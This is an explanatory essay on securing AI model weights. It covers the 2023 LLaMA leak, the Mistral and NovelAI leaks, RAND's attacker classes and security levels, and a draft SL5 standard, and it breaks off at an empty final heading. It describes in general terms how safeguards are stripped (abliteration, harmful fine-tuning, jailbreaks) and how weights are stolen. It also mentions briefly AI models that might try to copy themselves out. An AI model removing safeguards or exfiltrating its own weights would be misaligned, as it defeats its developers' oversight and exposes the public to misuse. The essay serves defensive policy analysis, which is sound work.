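# Weight security as a condition for withholding AI model weights

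## What does withholding weights do, and why does it depend on security?

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. Training adjusts billions of them until the model can write code, answer questions or plan experiments. They are stored in computer files, which run to terabytes for the largest models. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help. Some developers publish the files, while others keep them private, occasionally because they judge the model too dangerous to publish. For example, Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that Anthropic did not release its Mythos model publicly because of its hacking ability. Withholding the weights protects the public only while nobody leaks or steals the files.

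Weights attract thieves because they cost a great deal to make and little to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Anyone wanting to reproduce such a model would need the computing power to train it, the training data and the methods. Someone who has the weights needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. RAND estimated that running the model costs less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might be able to work it out from them.

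### What a holder can do that a user cannot

A person who uses a hosted model sends requests to the developer's servers and receives answers. Because the weights stay on those servers, the developer can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, cut off an account, update the safeguards or withdraw the model, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Anthropic used several of these powers after it found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development. It banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

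Someone who holds the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see the requests. Developers often surround a hosted model with filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a holder can leave these out. The model's tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from training and is stored in the weights, so the holder has to alter them to remove it, but this takes little work. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that further training on a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the model to write the examples. Another technique, "abliteration", removes the tendency to refuse. CBS News found more than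 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models.

The holder can also train the model for a harmful task and pass the result on. No developer can recall these copies. Casper and colleagues illustrate this by comparing two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, because it had published the weights and people were downloading them more than 3 million times a month.

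Users of hosted models can also get past safeguards with carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, though the host may notice and close the gap. The weights of a very large model are of little use to someone without the hardware to run it, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest downloadable models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. Smaller groups can still benefit, because one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model.

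A developer can also make the weights less useful to any holder by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. Such models resist harmful retraining far better than models given safeguards after training, but a holder can still supply the missing information through documents or search tools. More generally, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that access to weights "allows removal of most safeguards".

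### Publishing, hosting and internal use

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, set out seven degrees of access to a model. For weight security these reduce to three choices:

- **Open-weight release.** The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek with R1.
- **Hosted access.** The public can use the model, but only through the developer's servers. Anthropic offered Claude 4 in this way.
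- **Internal use.** Nobody outside the company can use the model at all, as with Google's Flamingo.

Hosted access and internal use both count as withholding, because the weights stay private even if a hosted model has millions of users. A developer that withholds weights can still publish them later. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that wrote its framework with Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI, first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then offered wider access through its servers, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A developer can't take back published weights, because people keep the copies they have downloaded.

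Keeping a model internal prevents misuse by customers, which a developer that hosts its model for them has to manage with filters and monitoring. It does not by itself prevent theft, because the weight files still exist. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) therefore requires safeguards against misuse by users, for models that could help someone cause severe harm, only when Google offers the model outside the company, while its provisions on securing the weights also cover further development. But hosting makes the weights harder to secure. RAND observes that a commercial service has to be online, which limits how far a developer can isolate the machines that hold the weights.

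Developers and governments usually decide whether to publish a model's weights based on what the model can do. The release threshold is the level of capability above which a developer or government says weights should not be published. The harm a release would add depends on uplift, which is how much more harm a person or group could do with the model than without it. A model that can answer detailed questions about pathogens gives little uplift to someone who can already download an equally good one.

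OpenAI's release of gpt-oss in August 2025 illustrates both ideas. The company retrained the model for harmful purposes, as an attacker might, and reported that the altered versions did not reach its threshold for high capability. On a test of practical biological knowledge, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to Zhang, but other downloadable models did about as well. OpenAI's researchers still concluded that the release could add some new biological capability.

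Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold should be lower for published weights than for a hosted model. The developer of a hosted model can turn some people away, while publication gives the model to everyone at once.

### The argument in steps

The case for tying withholding to security has four steps:

1. A developer withholds weights in order to deny a capability to certain people.
2. This works against a given person only while that person cannot get the capability another way.
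3. Leak and theft are two such ways.
4. The benefit of withholding therefore depends on preventing leaks and thefts.

The people in step 1 vary from model to model. Tse and colleagues list ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors whose expertise and computing power match an AI developer's. A company may want to keep a model from all of these groups, or only from one whose use of it the company fears.

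Step 2 covers more than security. A rival may publish an equally capable model, or someone may train a copy on the hosted model's answers, which is called distillation. Either would reduce the benefit of withholding even if the developer guarded its weights perfectly. Google acknowledges in its framework that some of its precautions lose much of their value to society unless other developers of equally capable models take them too.

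In a leak, someone with authorized access shares the weights without permission. In a theft, also called exfiltration, an intruder, or an insider acting for one, takes them. Leaks have certainly happened. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and its sources include material on the spread of Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025, although intruders had got into other systems at leading AI companies, including Microsoft's email. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has occurred, because a thief may keep quiet and, as the policy researcher Miles Brundage observes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, a company could suffer a break-in without the public finding out.

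Some companies use step 3 to argue for openness. In a July 2026 letter that Microsoft (2026) published, more than 70 companies urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, and wrote that closed models are not inherently safe because "they can be breached, misused, or fail". This is true, but it is not enough to justify publishing weights, because publication gives them to everyone with certainty, while withheld weights may never be stolen. The companies also argue that defenders need open models, which would be a reason for openness even if closed weights were perfectly safe.

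### Public copies and private copies

How a leak or theft affects the benefit of withholding depends on where the copy ends up. If it becomes public, the weights are no longer withheld from anyone. RAND therefore sees no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. Sites such as Hugging Face can remove the files, which Bengio and colleagues think deters many casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy that someone has stored or posted elsewhere.

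Theft of withheld weights may be worse than a planned release. A developer that intends to publish its weights can filter the training data and test how the model behaves after hostile retraining, while one that expects to keep them private may instead rely on filters and monitoring that stolen copies would lack. Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen weights could carry risks like those of open-weight models, "but potentially without any of the mitigations".

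If a thief keeps stolen weights private, only the thief has them. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee argues that a state would be unlikely to publish weights it had stolen. Publishing them would harm its diplomatic relations, and the developer could prove that the model was its own, for example by having trained it to respond to a secret passphrase. A state also wouldn't earn much by selling public access, since it would be competing with a developer that has more hardware and lower costs. Banerjee thinks a state would gain more by using the model secretly, especially if the model is unreleased and speeds up AI research. Activists who believe in open source might publish a stolen model on principle, though he considers that very unlikely. He describes the post as hastily written, and it argues from incentives because there are no known cases to examine.

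Suppose a developer withholds a model because it could help a terrorist group make a pathogen, and a foreign intelligence service steals the weights and tells nobody. The group is no closer to having the model, so withholding still does what the developer wanted. But if the developer had withheld the model to keep that foreign state from using it to attack power grids, the same theft would defeat the purpose entirely.

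A stolen copy may spread even if the thief first keeps it private. The thief could sell it, and Banerjee mentions buyers who might pay $100 million or more, though he doubts the market is large when downloadable models are only months behind. The copy could also leak from the thief.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

The four steps are compatible with two conclusions. The strong claim is that withholding achieves nothing without adequate security, so a developer that cannot keep out the most capable attackers might as well publish. The weak claim is that withholding becomes less valuable as security falls, but still has some value as long as some of the people who would misuse the weights cannot get them.

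In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, the security engineer Alec Muffett comes close to the strong claim. He compares weights with the source code of the Unix operating system, which programmers copied even though AT&T licensed it to universities under strict terms. He also cites the failed attempts to control cryptography and copied music. Copies spread freely in all these cases, so the comparison fits weights that become public much better than weights that one intelligence service keeps to itself.

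Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that closing American models would mainly disadvantage allies and smaller organisations, because China could steal the models anyway. Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway* quotes his view that "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy".

Brundage calls people "security doomers" if they think that nobody can protect AI systems from sophisticated state attackers, or that the effort would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He disagrees, at least about weights. But even someone who accepts the doomers' view need not accept the strong claim, because their view concerns only whether a state can get in, and the strong claim also requires that the theft undo the whole benefit of withholding. That would happen if stolen copies soon became public, or if the state were the only actor the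 developer wanted to keep out.

The four steps alone support only the weak claim. Choosing between the two claims requires evidence about what people have done with leaked weights, which attackers current defences can stop, and how soon everyone else will obtain a similar model anyway.

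## What happened when Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023?

LLaMA was a family of four language models that Meta built for researchers. Meta sent the weights only to people it had approved, but they leaked, and about a week after the announcement anyone could download them. RAND counted only one or two irreversible leaks of leading models, so this case provides much of the evidence about the effects of a leak.

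### The announcement, the torrent and the takedowns

Meta announced the LLaMA models on 24 February 2023, in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, or individual weights. Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) offered them under a licence that allowed only noncommercial research. Academics, industry laboratories and people in government or civil society could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case. Meta said it set these terms "to maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

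This arrangement, gated distribution, falls between open-weight release and hosted access. Only approved applicants received the files, which they could run on their own machines.

On Friday 3 March, someone posted a torrent of the model on 4chan, an anonymous message board, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. A torrent lets people download a file from one another's computers, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* gives the same date, but Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to Thursday evening, Indian time, and gives the poster's username as "llamanon".

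Someone then posted the torrent link on Meta's page on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They filed a pull request, a proposal to change a project's files, suggesting that Meta "save bandwidth" by distributing the model through the torrent. The proposal included the link to Meta's application form, which Analytics India Magazine read as a dig at the approval process.

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement printed in Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it conceded that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended its release strategy as balancing responsibility and openness. It also began asking websites to remove copies. In *Legal issue(s)* on Hugging Face, a staff member who posts as osanseviero announced that Meta had asked for one page to be removed. The staff member invited both sides to discuss the request in public.

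The largest takedown came on 20 March, when Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about the llama-dl project. Meta alleged that most of the project's copies infringed in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to the project's full network of 403 repositories. The project contained a script for downloading the weights from elsewhere, so its removal did not affect the torrent. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, the affected user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material. GitHub restored it, and Meta apparently took no further legal action.

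### Why one recipient was enough

The weights could be leaked without breaking into Meta's servers because Meta let approved applicants download them. *LLaMA*, the code repository that accompanied the model, explained that these applicants would receive an email with a signed link, a web address containing a code that authorises the download. The recipient pasted the link into a short script, which fetched the files.

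The person who made the torrent left their own Meta download link in it. Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), found the link while waiting for the torrent to finish. The link was still active, and he could use it even though Meta had issued it to someone else. He was soon downloading LLaMA directly from Meta at 220 megabytes a second, and he told his followers how to do the same.

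Meta cut off the link within two hours. Presser, who already had the files, spent the next 90 minutes copying them to a cloud storage service that charged nothing for downloads, then changed his script to use the new address. In shawwn's *llama-dl*, the project that Meta later tried to remove, he reported that the full set was 219 gigabytes and took under two hours to download. He assumed that thousands of people had obtained the model through his copy, though he gave no count. By then, revoking access to Meta's own server did not make the model any less available.

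With gated distribution, the risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of passing the files on, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of a leak is about 10% with 100 recipients, about 63% with 1,000, and over 99% with 5,000. The true figures for LLaMA are unknown. Meta's announcement didn't give the number of recipients, and in June 2023 two US senators were still asking how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023).

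Vetting lowers *p*, and so does the fear of being caught. Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker by comparing the link in the torrent with the links it had sent out. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked files contained a unique identifier for tracing leakers. But tracing happens after the files are out, so it helps only by deterring someone who knows about the identifier and fears the consequences.

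The leaker's identity is not publicly known. Presser inferred that the source was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, because the link was the kind Meta sent to applicants. This is plausible, but Meta refused to discuss the leak's origin with The Verge. Meta's remark about people circumventing the approval process could describe an approved researcher who broke the terms, someone who lied on the form, or someone who got hold of another person's link. The evidence that the files were genuine is stronger. The engineer Matthew Di Ferrante told The Verge that he had compared them with Meta's official copy and that they matched.

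Meta could have avoided this route by letting researchers use the model on its own servers. The senators asked whether Meta had considered doing so through an API (a connection over which programs send requests to a hosted model) or a restricted environment. They also acknowledged that having the full model allows research and testing that closed systems do not easily permit. Meta had wanted outsiders to study how the models worked and why they produced biased or false text. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, pointed out that leaks also harm this kind of research by reducing trust between companies and academics and making companies less willing to share.

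### From data centres to home computers

At first, few people could do much with the files. Biderman told The Verge that most people did not own the hardware to run the largest LLaMA. The model was also hard to use. Meta had not trained it to hold a conversation, so it continued whatever text the user typed. Presser found that Meta's default settings made it repeat itself endlessly, and he got much better results after adjusting them.

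Programmers quickly lowered the hardware barrier by shrinking the model, mainly through quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. The 65-billion-parameter model needs about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, but only about 65 at one byte, which fits on a single 80-gigabyte data-centre chip. Presser quotes a user who was renting one for $1.50 an hour. Analytics India Magazine reported that people had the smallest model working on a consumer graphics card over the first weekend, and that one researcher ran it on an ordinary processor at several words a second.

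Georgi Gerganov's program llama.cpp made this much easier by running LLaMA on personal computers. The programmer Willison (2023) described an explosion of activity around such models that spring. In April, Justine (2023), a contributor to llama.cpp, announced a new, faster way to load the weights.

The leak meant that far more people could use the new software, but it's hard to say how much of this activity depended on it. Justine told new users to request the weights from Meta, and anyone Meta had approved could use llama.cpp without a leaked copy. By the end of March, Gerganov had also added support for Cerebras-GPT, which its developer had published under a permissive licence.

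People also associate Stanford University's Alpaca with the leak, but the project did not need it because the researchers worked under Meta's research licence. They started from 175 human-written instructions and used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to produce about 52,000 more examples, each an instruction with an answer. They then trained the smallest LLaMA on these examples, a form of distillation. The team put the cost at under $500 for the examples and under $100 for the training. In the team's own small blind comparison, Alpaca's answers did about as well as those of text-davinci-003.

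Presser told The Verge on 6 March that a group might take a year or two to turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT. A week later, Stanford released Alpaca. It used a simpler training method than Presser had in mind and was much weaker than ChatGPT, but it followed instructions, which the original LLaMA did poorly. People with the leaked weights could repeat the process, so LLaMA's raw state protected against misuse only briefly. Stanford soon took its public demo offline. The senators attributed this to incorrect and troubling answers, and the press report they cited also mentioned rising costs.

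### The senators' letter and Llama 2

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the subcommittee, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023. They argued that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread widely, given how little it had done to protect the files, and that the company appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment. They also objected that LLaMA, when asked, wrote a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son in need of money, a request ChatGPT refused. They asked Meta what safeguards it had used, how it had tracked misuse since the leak, and whether it had a policy on when a model should not be available to the public.

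Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat to open-source*, but told a company meeting that Meta remained committed to open science. Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta announced Llama 2 in partnership with Microsoft. This time it let the public download the weights and, with some restrictions, use them commercially.

Meta stopped trying to limit who could hold its models. The leak may have influenced this decision, since it had shown that Meta could not enforce its restrictions and that many developers wanted the weights. However, Meta had favoured sharing models with researchers before the leak, so the timing does not show that the leak caused the decision.

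### Did the leak do any harm?

People who favour tighter control can point out that Meta limited access to prevent misuse, and the limit lasted about a week. They can argue that a developer who sends weights to a large group of outsiders should expect them to become public and should assess the risk as if it were publishing them. The leak is strong, if limited, evidence for this, because the files spread even though Meta removed the original link and pursued copies.

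Defenders of openness look at how people used the leaked files. After the leak, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish predicted "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Narayanan and Kapoor were sceptical in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023). They pointed out that models only slightly less capable had been available for years, and that disinformation was already cheap to produce, so making it cheaper would not remove the main obstacle. They thought the larger danger was personalised conversation, which can persuade people better than one message sent to everyone. Vipul Ved Prakash, an AI executive who had helped build a widely used anti-spam system, told VentureBeat that spammers had cheaper methods than language models.

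The documented misuse is minor. The senators cited people who used LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations with matches. Beyond that, they said only that it was "easy to imagine" spammers and criminals adopting it. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a chatbot that users prompted into hate speech, but the chatbot's maker said he had downloaded the model legitimately, so the example may be unrelated to the leak.

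This record is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Nobody could monitor the leaked copies, and it is not possible to tell from a fraudulent email which model wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor observed that there were no documented cases of malicious use, but they were writing within days of the leak, too early to see its effects. The evidence suggests that investigators traced no large, visible harm to LLaMA, but smaller harms could have gone unnoticed.

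LLaMA's limited ability is one likely reason. Meta's paper, *LLaMA*, reports that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most tests and that the largest version was competitive with the best models of early 2023. That made it an important release for researchers, but GPT-3 was already nearly three years old. By June 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates, had published a 40-billion-parameter model called Falcon. Christopher Manning, the director of Stanford's AI laboratory, considered Falcon better than LLaMA and told VentureBeat that language models would have spread in much the same way without Meta's release.

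If Manning is right, the leak brought forward by about three months what would have happened anyway. It would have helped criminals little, and keeping the weights secure would have prevented little. The two readings are therefore compatible, since the restrictions failed completely but the failure mattered little because the model was weak and others were about to publish better ones. Presser accepted that this could change. Asked to imagine people experimenting with nuclear weapons in their basements, he said AI was "not there yet", but thought it might become dangerous within ten years. LLaMA's harmless record gives little reassurance about a model as capable as Mythos.

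### The Mistral and NovelAI leaks

A model from the French developer Mistral leaked in much the same way in January 2024. An anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and people who tested it noticed that it resembled Mistral's private models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. He described the file as a compressed version of an older model, which Mistral had made by retraining Llama 2, and said that it carried a watermark. The leak happened even though Mistral had far fewer recipients than Meta, and they were paying customers with a business relationship to protect.

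NovelAI, a small company that sells AI tools for writing stories and making pictures, had its weights stolen. In October 2022 it announced that an intruder had entered its GitHub account and other repositories. Its code and image-generation models then circulated as a torrent. Unlike Meta, NovelAI had not sent these files to outsiders, but they became as public as the LLaMA weights. The image model was adapted from Stable Diffusion, which anyone could already download. NovelAI was not a leading AI developer, so the case is consistent with there being no confirmed theft from a frontier company.

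The LLaMA leak does not show how hard it would be to steal weights from a company like Meta, because Meta sent the files out itself. To take weights that have never left a developer's servers, a thief has to get into the network or recruit someone inside, reach the machines that hold the files, and copy hundreds of gigabytes or more without anyone stopping the transfer. The person who leaked LLaMA faced none of these obstacles, so the leak is not evidence for or against Zuckerberg's later argument that China could steal American models anyway.

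## What does it take to keep weights from each kind of thief?

Defences that stop a hobbyist may barely slow an intelligence service. RAND's 2024 study of weight security therefore sorts attackers into five classes and describes a level of protection meant to stop each. Much of the later work uses its terms.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels of protection

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and protection into five security levels (SL1 to SL5). Attackers in each class can do everything the class below can, and each security level adds measures to those of the levels below it.

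| Attacker | Protection that should stop it | Main additions at that level |
|---|---|---|
| **OC1:** hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | **SL1** | Commercial security products, multifactor authentication, access logs |
| **OC2:** professional hackers, and capable groups making a moderate or untargeted effort | **SL2** | Weights on servers only, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
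| **OC3:** major criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | **SL3** | Fewer people with access, approval by more than one person, interfaces that resist copying |
| **OC4:** standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | **SL4** | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing |
| **OC5:** the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority | **SL5** | A network with no outside connection, verified hardware, protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material |

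The classes describe operations more than organisations. A capable criminal group counts as OC2 when it attacks companies at random and as OC3 when it makes a serious effort against one company. The leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only a handful of operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the highest security level, compares an OC5 operation to 1,000 people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, expertise years ahead of public knowledge, and access the state has built up over decades. The protection a developer needs therefore depends partly on how much an attacker wants the model.

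RAND is less confident about SL5 than about the other levels. It defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" the matching attackers, but a system at SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them.

Employees first appear in the table at OC3. RAND groups them with outside criminals because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

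### How RAND arrived at the levels

RAND began by listing 38 ways an attacker might get closer to a model's weights, which it calls attack vectors. It sorted them into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's machines (4 vectors)
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords (4)
- undermining the system that controls access (4)
- bypassing the main defences, for example through a less secure copy of the weights (3)
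- methods specific to AI (5)
- getting at data or networks that are hard to reach, such as machines with no internet connection (3)
- entering buildings or reaching hardware, up to and including a military takeover (7)
- compromising suppliers (3)
- recruiting, pressuring or planting people (5)

Two of the AI-specific vectors, distillation and the related method of model extraction, copy a model without taking its files. RAND found real cases of most vectors on the list. It included a few others because most of the experts who commented thought them new but likely, or because several said states had secretly used them.

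Of the 32 experts RAND interviewed, 14 worked at leading AI companies, six were government security officials, and six came from the information security industry. The rest were specialists in insider threats and independent AI experts who had once worked at leading AI companies. RAND asked them how feasible each vector was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for a total of 190 scores. It then showed them its draft scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could debate one another. The published scores are rough averages. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought were wrong. It disregarded claims that the evidence contradicted, such as that a class of attacker could not do something it had already done.

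A score represents the likelihood that a single operation could carry out the attack against an ordinary technology company with SL1 protection. RAND counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker directly closer to the weights, even if further steps remained, so a high score does not mean that a thief would probably obtain the weights. An attack with a low score can still succeed if it is tried many times. If an attack works one time in twenty, 14 independent attempts give a slightly better than even chance of at least one success.

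RAND first placed each protective measure at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the vector the measure addresses, then adjusted the placements in further rounds with the experts. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company that has prepared only for criminals may not have considered them.

The experts largely agreed about digital break-ins and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers, spies and anything involving OC4 or OC5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND tried to compromise between these views in SL4 and SL5, so those levels are much less certain than SL1 and SL2.

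RAND gives reasons to think its scores understate the danger. The most advanced attackers usually go undetected for years, and many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the top state operations they know about never become public, so known cases are a biased sample. RAND also assumed that the thief was a foreign state acting in secret. A developer whose own government spies on domestic companies would find its weights harder to protect.

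### Why the levels are not a compliance standard

RAND describes its lists of measures as benchmarks "provided for informational purposes only", not a complete standard or a compliance regime. The right measures depend on the system, experts disagree about them, and the field changes quickly. A fixed list could also distract a security team from its own weak points. RAND is still fairly specific, because companies that each define security for themselves can reach wildly different ideas of what it requires. These differences matter more when a theft would also harm the public.

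A company can use the benchmarks to find gaps, such as a lack of protection against bribery, which strong software defences don't make up for. But carrying out every measure at a level doesn't prove that a system would withstand the matching attacker, because the scores behind the list are estimates and a company can carry out a measure badly.

In a separate study of how the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries enforce security, RAND identifies four foundations of a compliance regime: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The 2024 benchmarks could supply only a draft of the requirements. According to IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, no security standard exists specifically for AI data centres, although several are being developed. NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, scheduled July workshop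 talks on a RAND standard for SL3, on SL5, and on a data-centre framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### What changes from level to level

A company can reach the lower levels mostly by using good commercial products and configuring them strictly. RAND advises companies at SL1 against designing their own security tools, which would probably introduce more faults than they fixed. But even SL1 requires sensitive data to stay inside the organisation, a requirement that Meta's distribution of LLaMA to outside researchers would have failed.

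At SL2, the developer keeps the weights on servers, never on employees' laptops, and tracks every copy on its network. At SL3, it moves the weights to a small number of dedicated machines and cuts the number of people who can access them. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a reduction unnecessary, unworkable or not worthwhile.

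SL3 also requires more than one person to authorise sensitive actions, so a dishonest or blackmailed employee cannot act alone. Staff work with the weights through a hardened interface, a small, carefully reviewed program that lets them use the model but not copy the weights. RAND thinks this can ease the dispute over how many people should have access, since people who cannot copy the weights pose less of a risk.

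**Confidential computing.** Encryption protects stored weights, but a large model has to be decrypted to run because methods for computing on encrypted weights are still too slow, as Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference. Confidential computing, which RAND places at SL4, decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, so that even someone who controls the rest of the server cannot read them. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step, but in mid-2024 RAND judged that the technology was not ready for production. The chipmaker NVIDIA has since reported that it slows a running model very little, though the company was testing its own product. Another obstacle, as Thiergart and colleagues point out, is that the makers of commercial chips do not claim to protect against physical attacks on the hardware.

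At SL4, developers separate the machines that store weights from the rest of the network and limit how fast data can leave those machines. From this level on, they have to build the most important protections into hardware rather than rely on software alone. At SL5, the stored weights are on a network with no connection to the outside world.

**Suppliers.** At SL1, a company checks that software has a good reputation before using it. At SL3, it expects its suppliers to be about as secure as it is, and RAND includes air-conditioning providers in this. At SL5, it makes critical software and hardware itself or buys them from an extremely reliable source.

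RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that an attacker who defeats one layer with a method the defenders don't know about will still face the others. If an attacker can defeat any one layer half the time and the layers are independent, the attacker gets through two layers 25% of the time, four about 6% of the time, and eight about 0.4% of the time. In practice, the layers may share a weakness. Two layers that run on the same faulty chip, or that the same senior employee administers, could fail together.

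### Why SL5 needs government help

In 2024 RAND wrote that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and that implementing all its measures would probably require help from the national security community. It thought that commercial products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Developers would first have to create several of these measures, including special hardware that can run a model for users without exposing its weights.

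Part of the difficulty is that a company can't easily test its defences against techniques that only intelligence agencies have. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, proposes that American agencies such as the NSA and CIA stage mock attacks on important AI systems every quarter, because commercial testers cannot reproduce the methods of a leading state. The US government also has technology for protecting hardware against tampering that it has sometimes declined to share.

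Companies also lack some of a government's powers. They can ask job applicants for a detailed personal history but can check it only against sources a private employer may lawfully use. Thiergart and colleagues call such vetting "inherently limited" and leave open whether it could ever be enough. The best American encryption equipment is available only to the government and its contractors.

Nevo argues that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or sabotages its model, and falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes the same point about SL5, the highest level, where each added layer costs much more than the last and much of the benefit goes to the public. It concludes that only a government has the authority and capabilities that SL5 requires, which is a stronger claim than RAND's.

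RAND has since become more optimistic about one part of the problem. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, describes an SL5 facility that only runs finished models, and says that developers could build one today with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction. Engineers would prove mathematically that the most critical components behave as intended. Because the facility would have limited connections, fixed software and few visitors, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. RAND's next step is detailed design and prototyping, so the claim has not yet been tested in practice. The design does not protect weights during training.

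### The draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues' standard also covers training. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security staff from leading AI companies and government specialists. The March 2026 version is a preliminary draft, numbered 0.1, and supplements an existing NIST catalogue of security controls. It is written mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, whose most valuable model might never leave the building.

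The standard places one protected network inside another. The outer one, the SL5 network, has no external connections and can link several sites through encrypted lines. It contains "weight enclaves", which hold the weights and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave must fit within a single facility. Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively. Most experiments, including those that an AI model designs, take place in the outer network.

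The buildings follow American rules for rooms where officials handle the most sensitive intelligence. They normally have no windows, and their walls block radio signals. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned. Visitors pass through two interlocking doors, and at least two people with the highest internal clearance must be present at all times. The company assigns staff to five sensitivity levels and rescreens them every 13 to 18 months, with those at the top level rescreened most often.

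AI chips must resist physical tampering and keep the weights secret even from the computer that hosts them. The developer has to inspect hardware for counterfeit or altered parts, hold all outside data in a separate area, and screen that data for material designed to corrupt a model. According to the paper, this screening is an unsolved research problem, and the best existing methods don't work against sophisticated attackers.

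A developer that adopted these rules for a model could use it only internally, because the public cannot reach anything on the SL5 network. A company that earns its money from hosting a model would have to keep it below SL5, the top security level, or find a safe way to serve it from an isolated facility.

The draft covers only the measures that take years to prepare. Later versions are to add the many ordinary controls that SL5 also needs, and measures specifically for AI models that might try to copy themselves out. A company's own security chief would certify its buildings. The draft leaves open whether this means much compared with government inspection, and whether any long-distance connection can be safe from a state. It requires a physical limit on the data that can leave an enclave but does not set that limit.

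### What a limit on outbound data buys

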